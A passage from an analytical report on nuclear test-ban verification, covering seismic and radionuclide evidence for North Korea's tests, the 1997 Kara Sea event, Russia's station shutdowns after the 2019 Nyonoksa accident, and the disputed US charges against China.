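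Estimates of the yield varied much more. NORSAR, the seismological institute that serves as Norway's NDC, explained its calculation in *Summing up the nuclear test in North Korea on 3 September 2017*. It used the usual formula for estimating yield from magnitude, with a slope (b) of 0.75 and a constant (a) of 4.3. The constant came from a Russian test site, Novaya Zemlya, because nobody had reliable yields for Punggye-ri. For a magnitude of 6.1, the logarithm of the yield is (6.1 − 4.3) ÷ 0.75, or 2.4, which gives about 250 kilotons. With the hard-rock constant of 4.45, the same magnitude gives about 160 kilotons.

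NORSAR's first notice, *Large nuclear test in North Korea on 3 September 2017*, gave 120 kilotons from a magnitude of 5.8, but NORSAR had doubled that estimate within days. The German team estimated about 400 kilotons but warned that this was possibly too high, because its simulations suggested that the mountain's shape had strengthened the waves and added around 0.1 to the magnitude.

Analysts disagreed less about the aftershock, and their views converged over time. NORSAR thought the signal looked like natural movement in the Earth's crust but might have come from collapsing tunnels. The German team found that the ground had mostly moved inwards, as it would in a collapse. *Moment tensor analysis of the 3 September 2017 DPRK announced nuclear explosion* described the source as a closing crack. By April 2018 the CTBTO also considered the signal consistent with the collapse of a cavity.

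None of this cast doubt on the main conclusion. Everyone found a large, shallow explosion at a known test site, and North Korea had announced a successful hydrogen bomb test within hours. NORSAR called it a nuclear test on the first day, without waiting for radioactive evidence. It added that seismic data can't distinguish a hydrogen bomb from an ordinary fission bomb, though the explosion's size made North Korea's claim more credible. Gaebler and colleagues also treated all six North Korean explosions as nuclear while acknowledging that definitive proof might be missing.

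North Korea's announcement made the judgement much easier. If the country had denied testing, the seismic evidence of an explosion would have been the same, but governments would have had to argue from the explosion's size and location that it was nuclear.

### Small events that the bulletin misses

The bulletin is much less complete for small events. Kitov, who also co-wrote the 2012 manual chapter, counted more than 5,000 events in the reviewed bulletins for a region of western China and its surroundings between 2003 and 2025. Small earthquakes normally outnumber large ones in a fairly regular proportion. Below about magnitude 4.0, the number in the bulletin fell increasingly short of what that pattern predicts, so many real events were evidently missing.

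Waveform cross-correlation can recover some of the events that the standard detector misses in the same recordings. The standard detector reacts to any sudden increase in signal strength, whatever the signal's shape. Cross-correlation instead uses the recording of a known event as a template and slides it along the data to find a similar shape. This can reveal a signal weaker than the noise around it. In artificial noise, a computer can find an exact copy of a template at about a tenth of the noise's strength, though detection is harder in real noise.

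Kitov reports trials in which experienced IDC analysts reviewed events found this way. The additional events they confirmed all met the IDC's normal criteria and would enlarge the bulletin by 50% to 70%. Kitov has since used the method to look for a disputed Chinese test in June 2020.

Cross-correlation has an important weakness for detecting secret tests, because it needs a recording of an earlier nearby event as a template. That event must be within several kilometres when the stations are fairly near, or within tens of kilometres when they are far away. The method should therefore work best at established test sites and in areas with frequent earthquakes or mining. A state that chose a quiet, unused location would leave analysts without a good template. Analysts also need to check automatic matches, because a busy mining area can produce many similar signals.

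A missing entry in the bulletin is weak evidence that nothing happened, especially below magnitude 4. But a government can search the stored recordings again with a better method.

### Why outsiders can check the result

Independent checking works partly because the evidence is physical. North Korea could close its borders to inspectors, but it could not stop seismic waves from reaching Russia, Japan or Norway. Any country with a seismometer can collect some evidence of its own, even without access to the IMS.

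The number of sensors also makes the result harder to falsify. The IDC's mb for the 2009 test was an average from 45 stations, so an error of half a unit at one station would have moved it by only about 0.01. To change the result noticeably, someone would have to interfere with many stations in different countries and make the false signals fit one another. The signatures make it harder still to alter the recordings afterwards.

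Published methods let analysts find out why they disagree. Koch could identify the station with the bad reading because he knew which stations the IDC had used and how it had calculated the magnitude. NORSAR published the formula and constant behind its estimate of 250 kilotons, so anyone who prefers a different constant can quickly recalculate the yield.

Analysts also need events whose cause they already know, such as the 409 explosions used to derive the newer screening line. The CTBTO also compared the 2006 test at Punggye-ri with a 2002 earthquake in the region, using recordings from the same South Korean station. The earthquake had weak P waves and strong S waves, while the explosion had the reverse. Analysts have no test of known yield at Punggye-ri to compare against, because North Korea has never released reliable figures. This is a large part of why competent analysts with excellent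 recordings of the same explosion could estimate its yield at either 250 or 400 kilotons.

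## Two earlier disputes: the Kara Sea in 1997 and North Korea in 2010

North Korea's 2017 test was large, and the government announced it within hours. In two earlier disputes, analysts had to judge much smaller events that no government had announced as tests. In 1997 the United States suspected Russia of a nuclear test and took 80 days to drop the suspicion. Scientists still disagree about whether North Korea secretly tested a small device in May 2010.

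### The accusation against Russia

On 16 August 1997, less than a year after Russia signed the treaty, seismic stations recorded an event of about magnitude 3.5 near Novaya Zemlya. The Soviet Union had tested nuclear weapons on this Arctic island until 1990, and Russia still used the site for weapons research. The prototype IDC in Arlington, Virginia, automatically located the event about an hour after it happened. According to NORSAR's *The seismic event near Novaya Zemlya on 16 August 1997* (1997), the centre's initial analysis indicated that the event could have been on land and that its signals resembled those of an explosion.

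Two days later the CIA warned in a classified alert that Russia had probably carried out a nuclear test on the island. Smith (1997) reported in The Washington Post article *U.S. Officials Acted Hastily In Nuclear Test Accusation* that the State Department summoned the Russian ambassador and the senior US diplomat in Moscow delivered a similar complaint. On 27 August the US government released a statement about a seismic event "with explosive characteristics" near the test range.

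The next day Russia's atomic energy minister, Viktor Mikhailov, said it had been an ordinary earthquake under the Kara Sea, 60 miles from the island. The Jamestown Foundation's *Moscow Denies Nuclear Test* (1997) reported that Norway had also voiced suspicions. By October, however, Smith listed the Norwegian, British and French governments among those who thought the CIA had the location wrong.

### How seismologists placed it under the sea

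The simplest evidence came from a single station, KEV in northern Finland. P waves travel faster than S waves, so the gap between their arrivals grows with distance from the source. In *Testing the nuclear test-ban treaty* (1997), Paul Richards and Won-Young Kim, seismologists at Columbia University, compared KEV's recording of the 1997 event with its recording of a Soviet nuclear test in October 1990. The gap was about eight seconds longer for the 1997 event. They put that event 1,127 kilometres from the station, 79 kilometres farther than the 1990 explosion.

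One station gives only a distance, so this measurement could not locate the event, but it ruled out the test site. A Los Alamos National Laboratory study, *The 16 August 1997 Novaya Zemlya seismic event* (1997), added a second open station and placed the event under the Kara Sea, more than 100 kilometres southeast of the site. Richards and Kim pointed out that the sea there was about 400 metres deep. They argued that a nuclear test there was not credible without other evidence, such as underwater sound, radioactivity or a huge drilling operation.

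NORSAR and the Kola Regional Seismological Centre in Russia separately calculated very similar locations, both at least 100 kilometres from the test site. Arms Control Today's *CIA Says Seismic Event Near Russian Test Site Not a Nuclear Explosion* later gave the distance as 130 kilometres.

The analysts used both treaty stations and stations outside the treaty network.

| Station or network | Status | What it contributed |
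|---|---|---|
| Three primary stations | Treaty | Detected the event and gave a first location |
| ARCES, Norway | Treaty | Nothing, because it was under repair |
| Spitsbergen array | Treaty | Improved the location and revealed a second event |
| KEV, Finland | Open scientific network | Distance and wave comparison |
| Finnish network and Apatity array | National and regional | Improved the location |
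| Amderma, Russia | Data arrived weeks later through the Kola centre | Confirmed the second event |

The treaty data alone gave nearly the right location. The prototype centre's first automatic location was only a few tens of kilometres from NORSAR's best one. Richards and Kim noted that the margins of error around the location all lay within the Kara Sea, whichever model of the Earth's structure analysts used. The data US officials needed to doubt the CIA's location were therefore available within days from a centre in Virginia.

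### Was it an earthquake?

The evidence about the cause was weaker. At KEV, Richards and Kim found the low ratio of P to S waves typical of an earthquake, but they had no earthquake recordings from that station to publish alongside it. The Los Alamos study compared waves above 4 cycles per second and found that the event resembled the region's earthquakes and differed clearly from nuclear explosions. But NORSAR called the wave ratio inconclusive. It also found no surface waves, so it could not compare body-wave and surface-wave magnitudes.

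A second, smaller event seemed to support the earthquake explanation. NORSAR's analysts searched the Spitsbergen recordings by eye and found a magnitude 2.6 event from the same area a little over four hours after the first. The prototype centre had not listed it because it did not meet the centre's minimum criteria. Richards and Kim argued that aftershocks are common after earthquakes, whereas any aftershock of a small nuclear explosion at Novaya Zemlya would be too weak to detect. NORSAR thought several aftershocks would be perhaps the best indication of an earthquake, but found no more in the following two weeks.

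NORSAR concluded that the offshore location suggested an earthquake, but that the data were not enough to be sure. Most other seismologists who followed the case were more confident. In October, Lynn Sykes of Columbia described a strong consensus among experts in the United States, Britain, Norway and Canada that the event was a small earthquake.

### How Washington dropped the claim

US officials were slower to change their view. Richards and Kim report that in late September an official at the Defense Special Weapons Agency still called the event "unresolved", and one at the National Security Council said it was open to other interpretations. The Pentagon also withdrew permission for the prototype centre's director to present the data at a research symposium on 25 September. President Clinton had sent the treaty to the Senate two days earlier, and some critics were already using the event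 to argue that nobody could verify a test ban.

George Tenet, the CIA director, eventually asked four experts to review the case: a former deputy director of the agency, two physicists and a vice president of Sandia National Laboratory, a US weapons laboratory. In a statement on their findings on 4 November, the CIA said the tremor was almost certainly "not nuclear" and almost certainly unrelated to Russia's activities at the test site. It added that experts "cannot say with certainty" from the seismic data whether the cause was an earthquake or an explosion.

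The panel also agreed with the CIA that Russia had been carrying out weapons-related experiments at the test site in mid-August. This helps explain the mistake, because analysts who already knew about activity at the site connected it to a nearby seismic event. In its statement, the CIA acknowledged that such assessments had to be quick and depended on existing intelligence. Here that intelligence probably made the seismic evidence look more suspicious than it was.

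Outside seismologists seem to have contributed to the reversal. The CIA said it had convened the panel in response to questions from inside and outside the government, and the seismologists' location for the event was by then very hard to dispute. But the agency also credited its own more detailed analysis, and some US intelligence and defence officials had also rejected the original location. The government accepted the seismologists' argument that the event was not a nuclear test, but did not accept that it was an earthquake.

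The correction depended on people who could examine the evidence without the CIA's permission. Norway had a capable national institute with access to treaty data, and the Columbia researchers could use an open station run by the US Geological Survey and a group of American universities. Russia was right about the location, but other governments had little reason to trust its denial until independent analysts reached the same conclusion.

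### Unexplained radioactivity near North Korea

In the 2010 case, the first evidence was radioactive. Four stations around the Korean peninsula made unusual detections in the middle of May.

| Station | Network | First detection | Material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geojin, South Korea | South Korean national | 13 May | Xenon-133 and xenon-135 |
| Takasaki, Japan | Treaty | 15 May | Xenon-133 |
| Okinawa, Japan | Treaty | 15 May | Barium-140 and lanthanum-140 |
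| Ussuriysk, Russia | Treaty | 15 May | Lanthanum-140 |

Signatories had the readings from the three treaty stations. The Geojin readings became public because Kim Seon-dong, a member of South Korea's ruling party, disclosed them. According to Scientific American's *Isotopes Hint at North Korean Nuclear Weapons Tests in 2010*, experts who looked at the monitoring data could not explain the readings.

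Lars-Erik De Geer, a physicist at the Swedish Defence Research Agency, spent about a year on the problem. De Geer (2012) argued in *Radionuclide Evidence for Low-Yield Nuclear Testing in North Korea in April/May 2010* that the barium pointed to an underground explosion. Splitting uranium or plutonium atoms produces xenon-140, a gas that loses half its atoms every 13.6 seconds and turns into barium-140 within minutes. Barium is a solid, and the rock around an explosion would normally trap it. But if the xenon escapes within seconds, the barium can form in the open air, stick to dust and travel to a distant filter.

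The stations did not detect the radioactive iodine and tellurium that usually accompany an accidental release. De Geer concluded that something, probably rock, had held back everything except the gases. A reactor accident would not easily produce that combination.

He used the barium to date the explosion. Barium-140 decays into lanthanum-140, so the proportion of lanthanum rises over about the first week. The first Okinawa sample gave an estimate of 06:00 universal time on 11 May, with a range from the start of 10 May to the end of 11 May. Weather models showed that air from North Korea could have reached all four stations.

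The xenon readings from Geojin did not fit a single explosion, because they lacked another form of xenon that De Geer expected. He suggested that North Korea had carried out an earlier test in the same chamber, which would have left extra xenon-133. A North Korean newspaper had reported on 12 May that the country's scientists had achieved nuclear fusion on 15 April, so he proposed one test in mid-April and another in May.

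Others soon challenged the two-test scenario. Wright (2013), in *Low-Yield Nuclear Testing by North Korea in May 2010*, modelled how the radioactive material could have travelled from possible sources and favoured a single explosion. De Geer also revised his explanation in 2013. He now thought the cooling rock had trapped some of the elements that decay into xenon, which would change the mix of gases enough for one test to explain it. He later called the two-test scenario his biggest mistake in terms of credibility, though he still thought it had been a reasonable hypothesis at the time.

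### The search for a seismic signal

De Geer knew of no seismic detection, so he concluded that the May explosion was under 50 tonnes, or perhaps up to 200 tonnes with some decoupling. According to Richards (2015), the 50-tonne limit was based on advice from a phone call to NORSAR. It was a general estimate of what stations outside North Korea might miss. Nobody had yet searched the recordings from the days in question with the most sensitive methods.

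Richards, Kim and their Columbia colleague David Schaff did that within about three months of De Geer's claim becoming public. Their paper, *Seismological Constraints on Proposed Low-Yield Nuclear Testing in Particular Regions* (Schaff, Kim and Richards, 2012), used recordings from MDJ, an open station in northeastern China about 370 kilometres from the test site. They used the signals from North Korea's 2006 and 2009 tests as templates and looked for similar shapes on five days, 14 to 16 April and 10 to 11 May. As a check, they first used the 2006 template to find the 2009 test, which gave a correlation of 0.20. With the 2009 template, the highest correlation on the five days was 0.07.

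They concluded that any explosion close to the known tests must have been below magnitude 1.15 on the April days and 1.39 on the May days. With the formula they used, magnitude 1.39 corresponds to well under a tonne. They settled on a more cautious limit of about a tonne, partly because MDJ had clearly recorded some chemical explosions of one to two tonnes in 1998. That limit was still far below De Geer's 50 tonnes. Elsewhere in northeastern North Korea, where the templates might not work, they could rule out only events above about magnitude 2.

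Their search ruled out a well-coupled 50-tonne test at the known site on those days, but not a test of about a tonne. Richards also worried about false accusations. "You could start a war," he told State of the Planet (2012), a Columbia University news site.

The search had stopped at midnight at the end of 11 May. In January 2015, Miao Zhang and Lianxing Wen reported in *Seismological evidence for a low-yield nuclear test on 12 May 2010* that a small seismic event had occurred at 00:08:45 on 12 May, less than nine minutes after that cutoff. They had used Chinese stations 80 to 200 kilometres from the test site, much closer than MDJ. They placed the event less than a kilometre from the 2009 test, gave it a magnitude of 1.44 and called it a nuclear explosion with a yield of 2.9 tonnes, give or take 0.8.

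In *Electronic Supplement to Seismological Evidence for a Low-Yield Nuclear Test*, Zhang and Wen estimated the error in their location by shrinking the recordings of North Korea's 2013 test to about one fifteen-thousandth of their size and adding the background noise from 2010. Their yield estimate was less certain than it looked. The usual formula, with a slope of 0.75 and a constant of 4.25, gives only about 0.2 tonnes for a magnitude of 1.44. Zhang and Wen got a much larger figure because they assumed the explosion was 230 metres down, far deeper than normal for such a small device, and corrected for the weaker signal they expected from that depth.

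### The same recordings, opposite conclusions

The Columbia group at first reported "some confirming evidence" for the new claim in a June 2015 conference abstract, *Discussion of a claimed explosion on 12 May 2010 in North Korea*. The group also noted that Zhang and Wen's data were not available for open research. Sean Ford and William Walter of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory used open data from a temporary network in China to confirm that there had been a seismic event. But they found that treaty stations should have detected it if it had been as large and as close to the earlier tests as Zhang and Wen thought.

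The Columbia researchers then obtained recordings from another temporary network, the Dongbei network, which had run near the Chinese side of the border. They worked with Karl Koch, who had re-examined the IDC's measurements of the 2009 test. In *Evaluation of a Seismic Event, 12 May 2010, in North Korea*, Kim, Richards and colleagues calculated that the matching signals at five stations were extremely unlikely to be a coincidence. They placed the event 4 to 10 kilometres southwest of the 2009 test, which could explain why the treaty stations had missed it. Its magnitude was about 1.5, equivalent to a yield of around one tonne of TNT if the event was an explosion, though they thought the yield estimate could be wrong by up to a factor of five.

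To judge the cause, they measured the ratio of P to S waves in 12 known earthquakes and 12 known explosions recorded at MDJ. They combined the ratios at four frequencies using a formula in which positive scores indicate explosions and negative scores indicate earthquakes. The formula classed all 24 events correctly. It also correctly classed the Dongbei recordings of the 2006 and 2009 nuclear tests as explosions, but it classed the May 2010 event as an earthquake. The researchers could not get Zhang and Wen's recordings, so they read the wave ratios off a graph in Zhang and Wen's paper. Using those ratios, the formula also classed the event as an earthquake.

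This method's main weakness was that the researchers developed the formula at one station and applied it at others. MDJ had no usable recording of the event because waves from another event had arrived at the same time. When the researchers instead applied a formula based on a different temporary network to MDJ's recordings, it classed about half of the earthquakes as explosions. They blamed poor data from that network and a shortage of known events, and stressed that they had no "rigorous evidence" that the May event was an earthquake.

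*Reexamination confirming additional seismic evidence* (2025) used Dongbei recordings and reached the opposite conclusion, classifying the event as a small explosion within 2 kilometres of the 2009 test. It also found that the signs of an explosion differ from station to station, so analysts should classify events separately at each one. If that is right, it undermines the method behind the earthquake finding. The 2025 result therefore deserves some weight, but it needs an independent check because small changes in the choice of reference events and stations have already produced opposite answers.

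### Did the gas and the tremor have the same cause?

Even if the tremor was an explosion, it may have been too small to explain the radioactivity. The seismic signal suggests a yield of a few tonnes at most, unless the explosion was decoupled, meaning set off in a cavity that weakened the signal. De Geer estimated in *The Great 2010 DPRK Nuclear Test Debate* (2015) that the gas could have come from a test of around 100 tonnes. He suggested that North Korea had used a cavity of about 3,000 cubic metres, which he thought it could dig unnoticed in an active mining area.

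Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control analyst, found this plausible but unlikely. In an earlier article for 38 North, a website on North Korea, he argued that someone would surely have noticed the construction of such a large cavity (*The Great 2010 DPRK Nuclear Test Debate*, 2015). Kim and colleagues added that decoupled explosions tend to have even stronger P waves relative to S waves than ordinary explosions do, whereas they had found the reverse. An explosion close to one wall of a cavity might behave differently, but there was very little experience with such tests.

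Lewis also thought that supporters of the claim were treating coincidences as evidence. North Korea's newspaper had gone to print before the 12 May tremor, so its fusion report could not have been a reaction to it. De Geer replied that officials might have prepared the announcement in advance, though he accepted that this was the weakest part of his case. Lewis wanted a closer look at other possible sources of the gas, such as a Japanese reactor that had started up on 9 May and set off radiation alarms, which the authorities later called false. De Geer answered that Wright had examined the alternatives carefully and found none that explained the gas.

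The barium is the strongest evidence for a test, because no one has offered a convincing alternative that would release xenon so quickly while holding back iodine. The seismic evidence adds much less, because competent analysts disagree about both the location and the cause. Satellite images did not settle the question either, according to 38 North's *The Great 2010 DPRK Nuclear Test Debate Continues* (2015). Lewis's verdict in 2015 was "not proven". The 2025 study strengthens the case for a test but does not end the dispute.

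Outside checking corrected several claims. De Geer gave up the two-test scenario within about two years, and the Columbia group showed within months that his seismic limit was far too high for the known test site. A later search found an event just outside the period the group had examined. But no government seems to have changed its public position on North Korea as a result, and the argument stayed mostly among scientists.

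Those scientists could not make the IDC investigate. Schaff and colleagues noted that a member state would have to request a formal IDC analysis, and they knew of no study that had used the treaty's seismic data to test De Geer's claim. Lewis argued that an on-site inspection could have settled the matter, but an inspection would have required the treaty to be in force with North Korea as a member.

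## When the host state's stations stop sending

Equal access covers only the data that reach Vienna. The treaty puts the monitoring network under CTBTO's authority, but host states own and operate the stations under paragraph 17 of Article IV. Signatures can show that nobody altered a recording on its way to the IDC, but they can't ensure that a station sends one. AI developers would have similar control if they could choose which test results to share.

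In August 2019 several radionuclide stations in Russia stopped sending data within days of a nuclear accident there. The following year the United States accused China of often blocking data from its stations.

### What the host controls

A station can stop sending data because its equipment breaks, even if no one is trying to hide anything. Replacement parts can then get stuck in customs. To speed up repairs, the CTBTO seeks agreements with host states to exempt its equipment from taxes and duties. At the end of 2025, according to the CTBTO, 50 of the 89 host states had signed one and 42 of the agreements were in force. The CTBTO's *Annual Report 2019* (2020) warned that the lack of an agreement can cause major delays in maintaining stations, which can reduce the supply of data.

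The CTBTO also pays some operators under contract to run their stations after certification. A certified station without a contract may send no data. In 2019 these contracts cost $19.6 million and covered 181 facilities, an average of about $108,000 each.

The data may also pass through a government institution on their way to Vienna. Recordings from China's seismic arrays at Hailar and Lanzhou, for example, go through the National Data Centre in Beijing, according to CTBTO's *Four more IMS stations certified* (2017).

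### The accident at Nyonoksa

On 8 August 2019 an explosion at the Nyonoksa weapons test site, on Russia's White Sea coast, killed at least five employees of Rosatom, the state nuclear company. Rosatom said the accident involved "isotope power sources". In Severodvinsk, a city 25 kilometres away, radiation briefly rose from a normal 0.11 or so microsieverts an hour to 2, according to the University of Vienna's *The nuclear accident of 8 August 2019 in Nyonoksa near Severodvinsk (Russia)*.

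The CTBTO announced on 10 August that four of its stations, one seismic and three infrasound, had detected an event coinciding with the explosion. Radionuclide stations might have shown what exploded, because a reactor releases a different mix of radioactive substances than a "nuclear battery", which uses the heat of natural radioactive decay.

Russia had seven working radionuclide stations in the network. Webb (2019) reports in *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns* that only two were still sending data by 13 August. Lassina Zerbo, then the CTBTO's executive secretary, published a simulation of where the wind would have carried any radioactive material. The University of Vienna took the material's arrival times from that simulation.

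| Station | Stopped sending | Simulated arrival of the plume | Sending again by 20 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubna | 10 August | 10 August | No |
| Kirov | 10 August | 11 August | No |
| Zalesovo | 13 August | 13 August | No |
| Bilibino | 13 August | Possibly 15–18 August | Yes |
| Peleduy | By 13 August | No estimate | Yes |

The two stations that kept sending data, at Ussuriysk and in Kamchatka, were away from the plume, according to Meduza's *Russian officials have openly acknowledged the country's August 8 nuclear blast*.

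Russian officials told the CTBTO that the silent stations had "communication and network issues". On 20 August, The Moscow Times' *Some Russian Radiation Sensors Back Online After Rocket Explosion, Monitor Says* (2019) reported that Peleduy and Bilibino were transmitting again and sending the data they had not sent earlier, which suggests that they had kept recording. Zerbo praised the "excellent cooperation" of the Russian station operators.

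### Could five stations have failed by chance?

Ferenc Dalnoki-Veress, a scientist at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies in California, calculated the odds that five stations would independently go quiet within days of each other. According to Pollack (2019), in *The Odds of Simultaneous Multiple Independent Detector Failures*, he found this extraordinarily unlikely, and even less likely that they would do so just after a nearby radiological accident.

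A simple calculation shows why. Suppose that each station has a 5% chance of breaking down in any four-day period, and that a breakdown at one station has no effect on the others. There are 21 ways to choose five stations out of seven, so the chance that exactly five break down in the same four days is:

21 × 0.05⁵ × 0.95² ≈ 0.000006

The probability is about 1 in 170,000. This assumes, for illustration, that each station has a 5% chance of breaking down. Even if that chance were 20%, the probability would still be only about 1 in 230.

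Peleduy may not belong in the count. The CTBTO's report for 2019 lists it among the stations that had new equipment installed and approved that year, so it could have been offline for an ordinary reason. Four of the other six stations failed. If each had a 5% chance of failing, the odds of that are about 1 in 12,000.

The weakest assumption is that the failures were independent. The Russian Defence Ministry ran all the stations, and the stations may have shared a communications link or a contractor. Even a 1% chance of a shared fault in those four days would make it a far more likely explanation than five separate breakdowns, so the calculation rules out coincidence but not a single technical problem.

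The timing is evidence against a shared fault. The stations stopped sending data at different times, Dubna and Kirov just before the simulated plume reached them, while the stations least likely to detect anything kept working. Michael Schöppner, a scientist in Vienna who worked closely with the CTBTO, says in *What is Russia hiding after radioactive blast?* (Bushuev and Lasica, 2019) that this pattern could indicate a deliberate shutdown. Bilibino fits the pattern less well, because it is in the far east of Russia and the plume may never have reached it.

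The Defence Ministry also had a motive, since Meduza reported that it had carried out the missile test that led to the explosion. A deliberate shutdown is the most likely explanation, although the evidence is circumstantial.

### Whether Russia had to send the data

On 20 August Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said sending the data was "strictly voluntary" for any country. He added that the CTBTO's mandate did not cover the development of weapons.

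Ryabkov was largely right about the treaty. States will be obliged to provide station data only once the treaty is in force, so Russia's ratification in 2000 did not oblige it to send any.

But a right to stop sending data does not explain why the stations stopped. If the cause was a network fault, Russia did not need to defend its right to withhold data. Ryabkov's statement was consistent with the technical explanation but made it less convincing.

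His point about the mandate could still cause trouble after the treaty enters into force. The treaty text published by CTBTO (2022) forbids states from interfering with the verification system, but "without prejudice to" their right to protect sensitive activities unrelated to the treaty. Russia could argue that this right covers a failed missile engine. That reading would be strained, because a silent station also can't detect a nuclear test. Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association in Washington, said that hiding the missile's technical details was not a legitimate reason to cut off test-ban data.

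### What the silence hid

Russia failed to hide that the accident involved a nuclear reactor. In late August its weather and environment agency, Roshydromet, reported finding strontium-91, barium-139, barium-140 and lanthanum-140 in Severodvinsk. These isotopes come from nuclear fission, so a nuclear battery alone could not explain them. Hecla and Kemp (2026), in *Modeling the Performance of the Burevestnik Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile*, conclude that the reactor of a Burevestnik missile suffered a runaway chain reaction while a team was recovering it. They also describe the station shutdowns as deliberate.

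Before Roshydromet released its results, outside analysts could easily reach the wrong conclusion. In its first analysis, the University of Vienna listed several reasons to believe Russia's account of an isotope power source. It calculated that 100 kilograms of cobalt-60 could supply about 2 megawatts, enough to power a cruise missile. After the results came out, the university added an update saying they pointed to a reactor accident.

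The gap in the data may still have kept details of the engine secret. Pollack noted that the four substances confirmed fission but revealed little else. A fuller list, with the amount of each, could have told foreign experts more about the reactor's design.

### The charge against China

In *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2020), the US State Department accused China of having "frequently blocked the flow of data" from its stations, even after certification. According to the report, the stations sent nothing for more than a year before transmissions resumed in August 2019. The department released a summary on 15 April 2020 and the full text that June.

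The report gave this as one reason for concern that China might be carrying out very small nuclear tests at Lop Nur, its test site. But it also said there were "other, more plausible explanations" for the missing data. The United States could not rule out that activity at Lop Nur had broken China's promise not to test.

The CTBTO agreed that there had been a gap but gave a different reason for it. A spokeswoman quoted in Fox Business' *Possible Chinese nuclear testing stirs US concern* said that all the certified Chinese stations stopped sending data in 2018, after testing and certification were complete, while the CTBTO and the station operators were still negotiating contracts to run them. The negotiations finished in August 2019, and all five certified stations started sending again. The spokeswoman said there had been "virtually no interruption" since September 2019.

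China's foreign ministry called the US allegations groundless. Its spokesman, Zhao Lijian, said on 16 April that China remained committed to its testing moratorium, and accused the United States of preparing to resume testing if called upon. Zhao did not explain the gap in data in the remarks quoted in *U.S. Makes Noncompliance Charges* (Kimball, 2020).

The CTBTO's explanation fits the evidence better than the US charge. All five stations stopped after certification and returned when the contracts were ready. A government hiding a particular test would have needed only a short interruption. But Kimball seems too generous in calling the gap part of the normal certification process, because the stations were already certified and the world went without their data for over a year. China could have used the negotiations as an excuse to withhold data, though there is no direct evidence that it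 did.

The State Department's next annual report repeated its concern about Lop Nur but left out the charge about station data, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns*. The United States now says China carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. The gap in station data can't explain the lack of evidence for that test, because the stations had resumed sending ten months earlier.

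### What other countries' stations can replace

A host state can stop its own stations from sending data, but it can't stop seismic waves or low-frequency sound from crossing its borders. Russia could not have hidden the Nyonoksa explosion by switching off radionuclide stations, and the CTBTO had announced that it had detected the blast before most of them stopped sending. Losing one country's stations would hardly matter for a large nuclear test, since the network detected North Korea's tests without a station there.

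Governments can also use their own instruments. A Norwegian station outside the treaty network picked up radioactive iodine in the days after the Nyonoksa accident, although the wind had been blowing away from Norway. Hecla and Kemp call these measurements suggestive but not decisive, because they included no other fission products.

Jeffrey Lewis, the arms control analyst who had doubted the 2010 North Korean test, thought withholding the Russian data was pointless. He told Reuters, in a report carried by The Fiji Times, that the network was "too dense for one country withholding data to hide an event".

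That is true of the explosion itself, but less so of the radioactive evidence. In the simulation, the plume first reached an IMS station outside Russia on 18 August, ten days after the accident, at Ulaanbaatar in Mongolia. By then it would have been much more dilute, and some of the most useful substances would have decayed. Strontium-91 loses half its atoms in just under ten hours, so about 2% would have been left when the plume reached Dubna, but less than a ten-millionth when it reached Ulaanbaatar.

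The same problem could affect the detection of a nuclear test. The designers of the radionuclide network aimed for a 90% chance of detecting an explosion within 10 days with the full network, according to *Xenon-133 Coverage of Nuclear Explosion Monitoring*. A large country that switched off its own stations could delay or prevent detection, especially if little gas escaped.

### When a gap is suspicious

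Every signatory can see when a station's data are missing, so a host can't withhold them secretly. Outside experts began asking about the Dubna and Kirov stations within days of Zerbo's public statements, and the missing data drew more attention to the accident. Lewis wrote at the time that "making guilty parties act guilty" is an underrated part of verification.

A gap in a station's data reveals less if the station often fails anyway. In 2025 the CTBTO made 18 urgent purchases for stations that were out of action or at risk of it, including some in Canada, Japan and New Zealand as well as China and Russia. *Successes in Improving Data Availability to RN Station with Long Term Issues* (Hamani, Mascarenhas and colleagues, 2019) describes radionuclide stations that had problems for years. Other governments could infer almost nothing from a breakdown at one of these. A host that neglected its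 stations would therefore find it easier to hide a deliberate shutdown.

Gaps in the data can also prompt political complaints. Israel has objected that some stations in other Middle Eastern countries do not provide data, according to Reaching Critical Will's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty languishes amidst geopolitical standoffs*.

### Small events near the host's own stations

Other countries' stations are much less able to make up for the missing data when an event is small. The nearest stations usually have the clearest recordings, and in a large country they may all belong to the government under suspicion.

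Losing one station can keep an event out of the IDC's reviewed bulletin, which requires the event's signals to have a total weight of at least 4.6. First arrivals at three primary arrays give an event up to 5.4. If one of those arrays stops sending, the total falls to 3.6 and the event drops out of the bulletin, unless analysts find more signals at other primary stations. If Hailar and Lanzhou were two of the three arrays and both stopped sending, the total would fall to 1.8, too low even for the automatic lists.

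Analysts could still search recordings from abroad for a faint signal, but even if they found one, they might not be able to identify its cause. Researchers needed stations close to the border to detect the disputed tremor in North Korea in May 2010, and they still disagree about whether it was an explosion. A small state could see that nearby stations had stopped sending data during such an event, but it could not tell from the gap what they had missed.

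## The disputed Chinese event of June 2020

In February 2026 the United States accused China of secretly testing a nuclear device on 22 June 2020. The seismic evidence came from a treaty station in Kazakhstan, so every signatory had a right to the recording. Two days after US officials gave the details, NORSAR in Norway published a much more cautious interpretation of the signal. No other case comes as close to a small state using shared data to check a great power's claim.

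### The accusation and the CTBTO's two answers

Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva on 6 February 2026 that China had carried out nuclear explosive tests, including the one in June 2020, and had hidden them by decoupling. He also said that China was preparing for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. The official text, DiNanno's *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* (2026), gives no time of day, magnitude or station. Washington had never before directly accused China of violating its obligations as a treaty signatory, according to Liang's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (2026).

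Robert Floyd, the CTBTO's executive secretary, replied the same day that the network had detected nothing with the characteristics of a nuclear test explosion at the time of the alleged test. *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, by Rodgers and Bermudez, quotes him as saying that more detailed analysis had not changed this. On 11 February China's ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, said that Floyd's statement "fully demonstrates" that the charge was groundless, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *China's Permanent Representative to the UN and Other International Organizations in Vienna* (2026). Li's claim went too far, because Floyd had also said that the network can detect explosions of about 500 tonnes or more, and the United States was alleging a smaller one.

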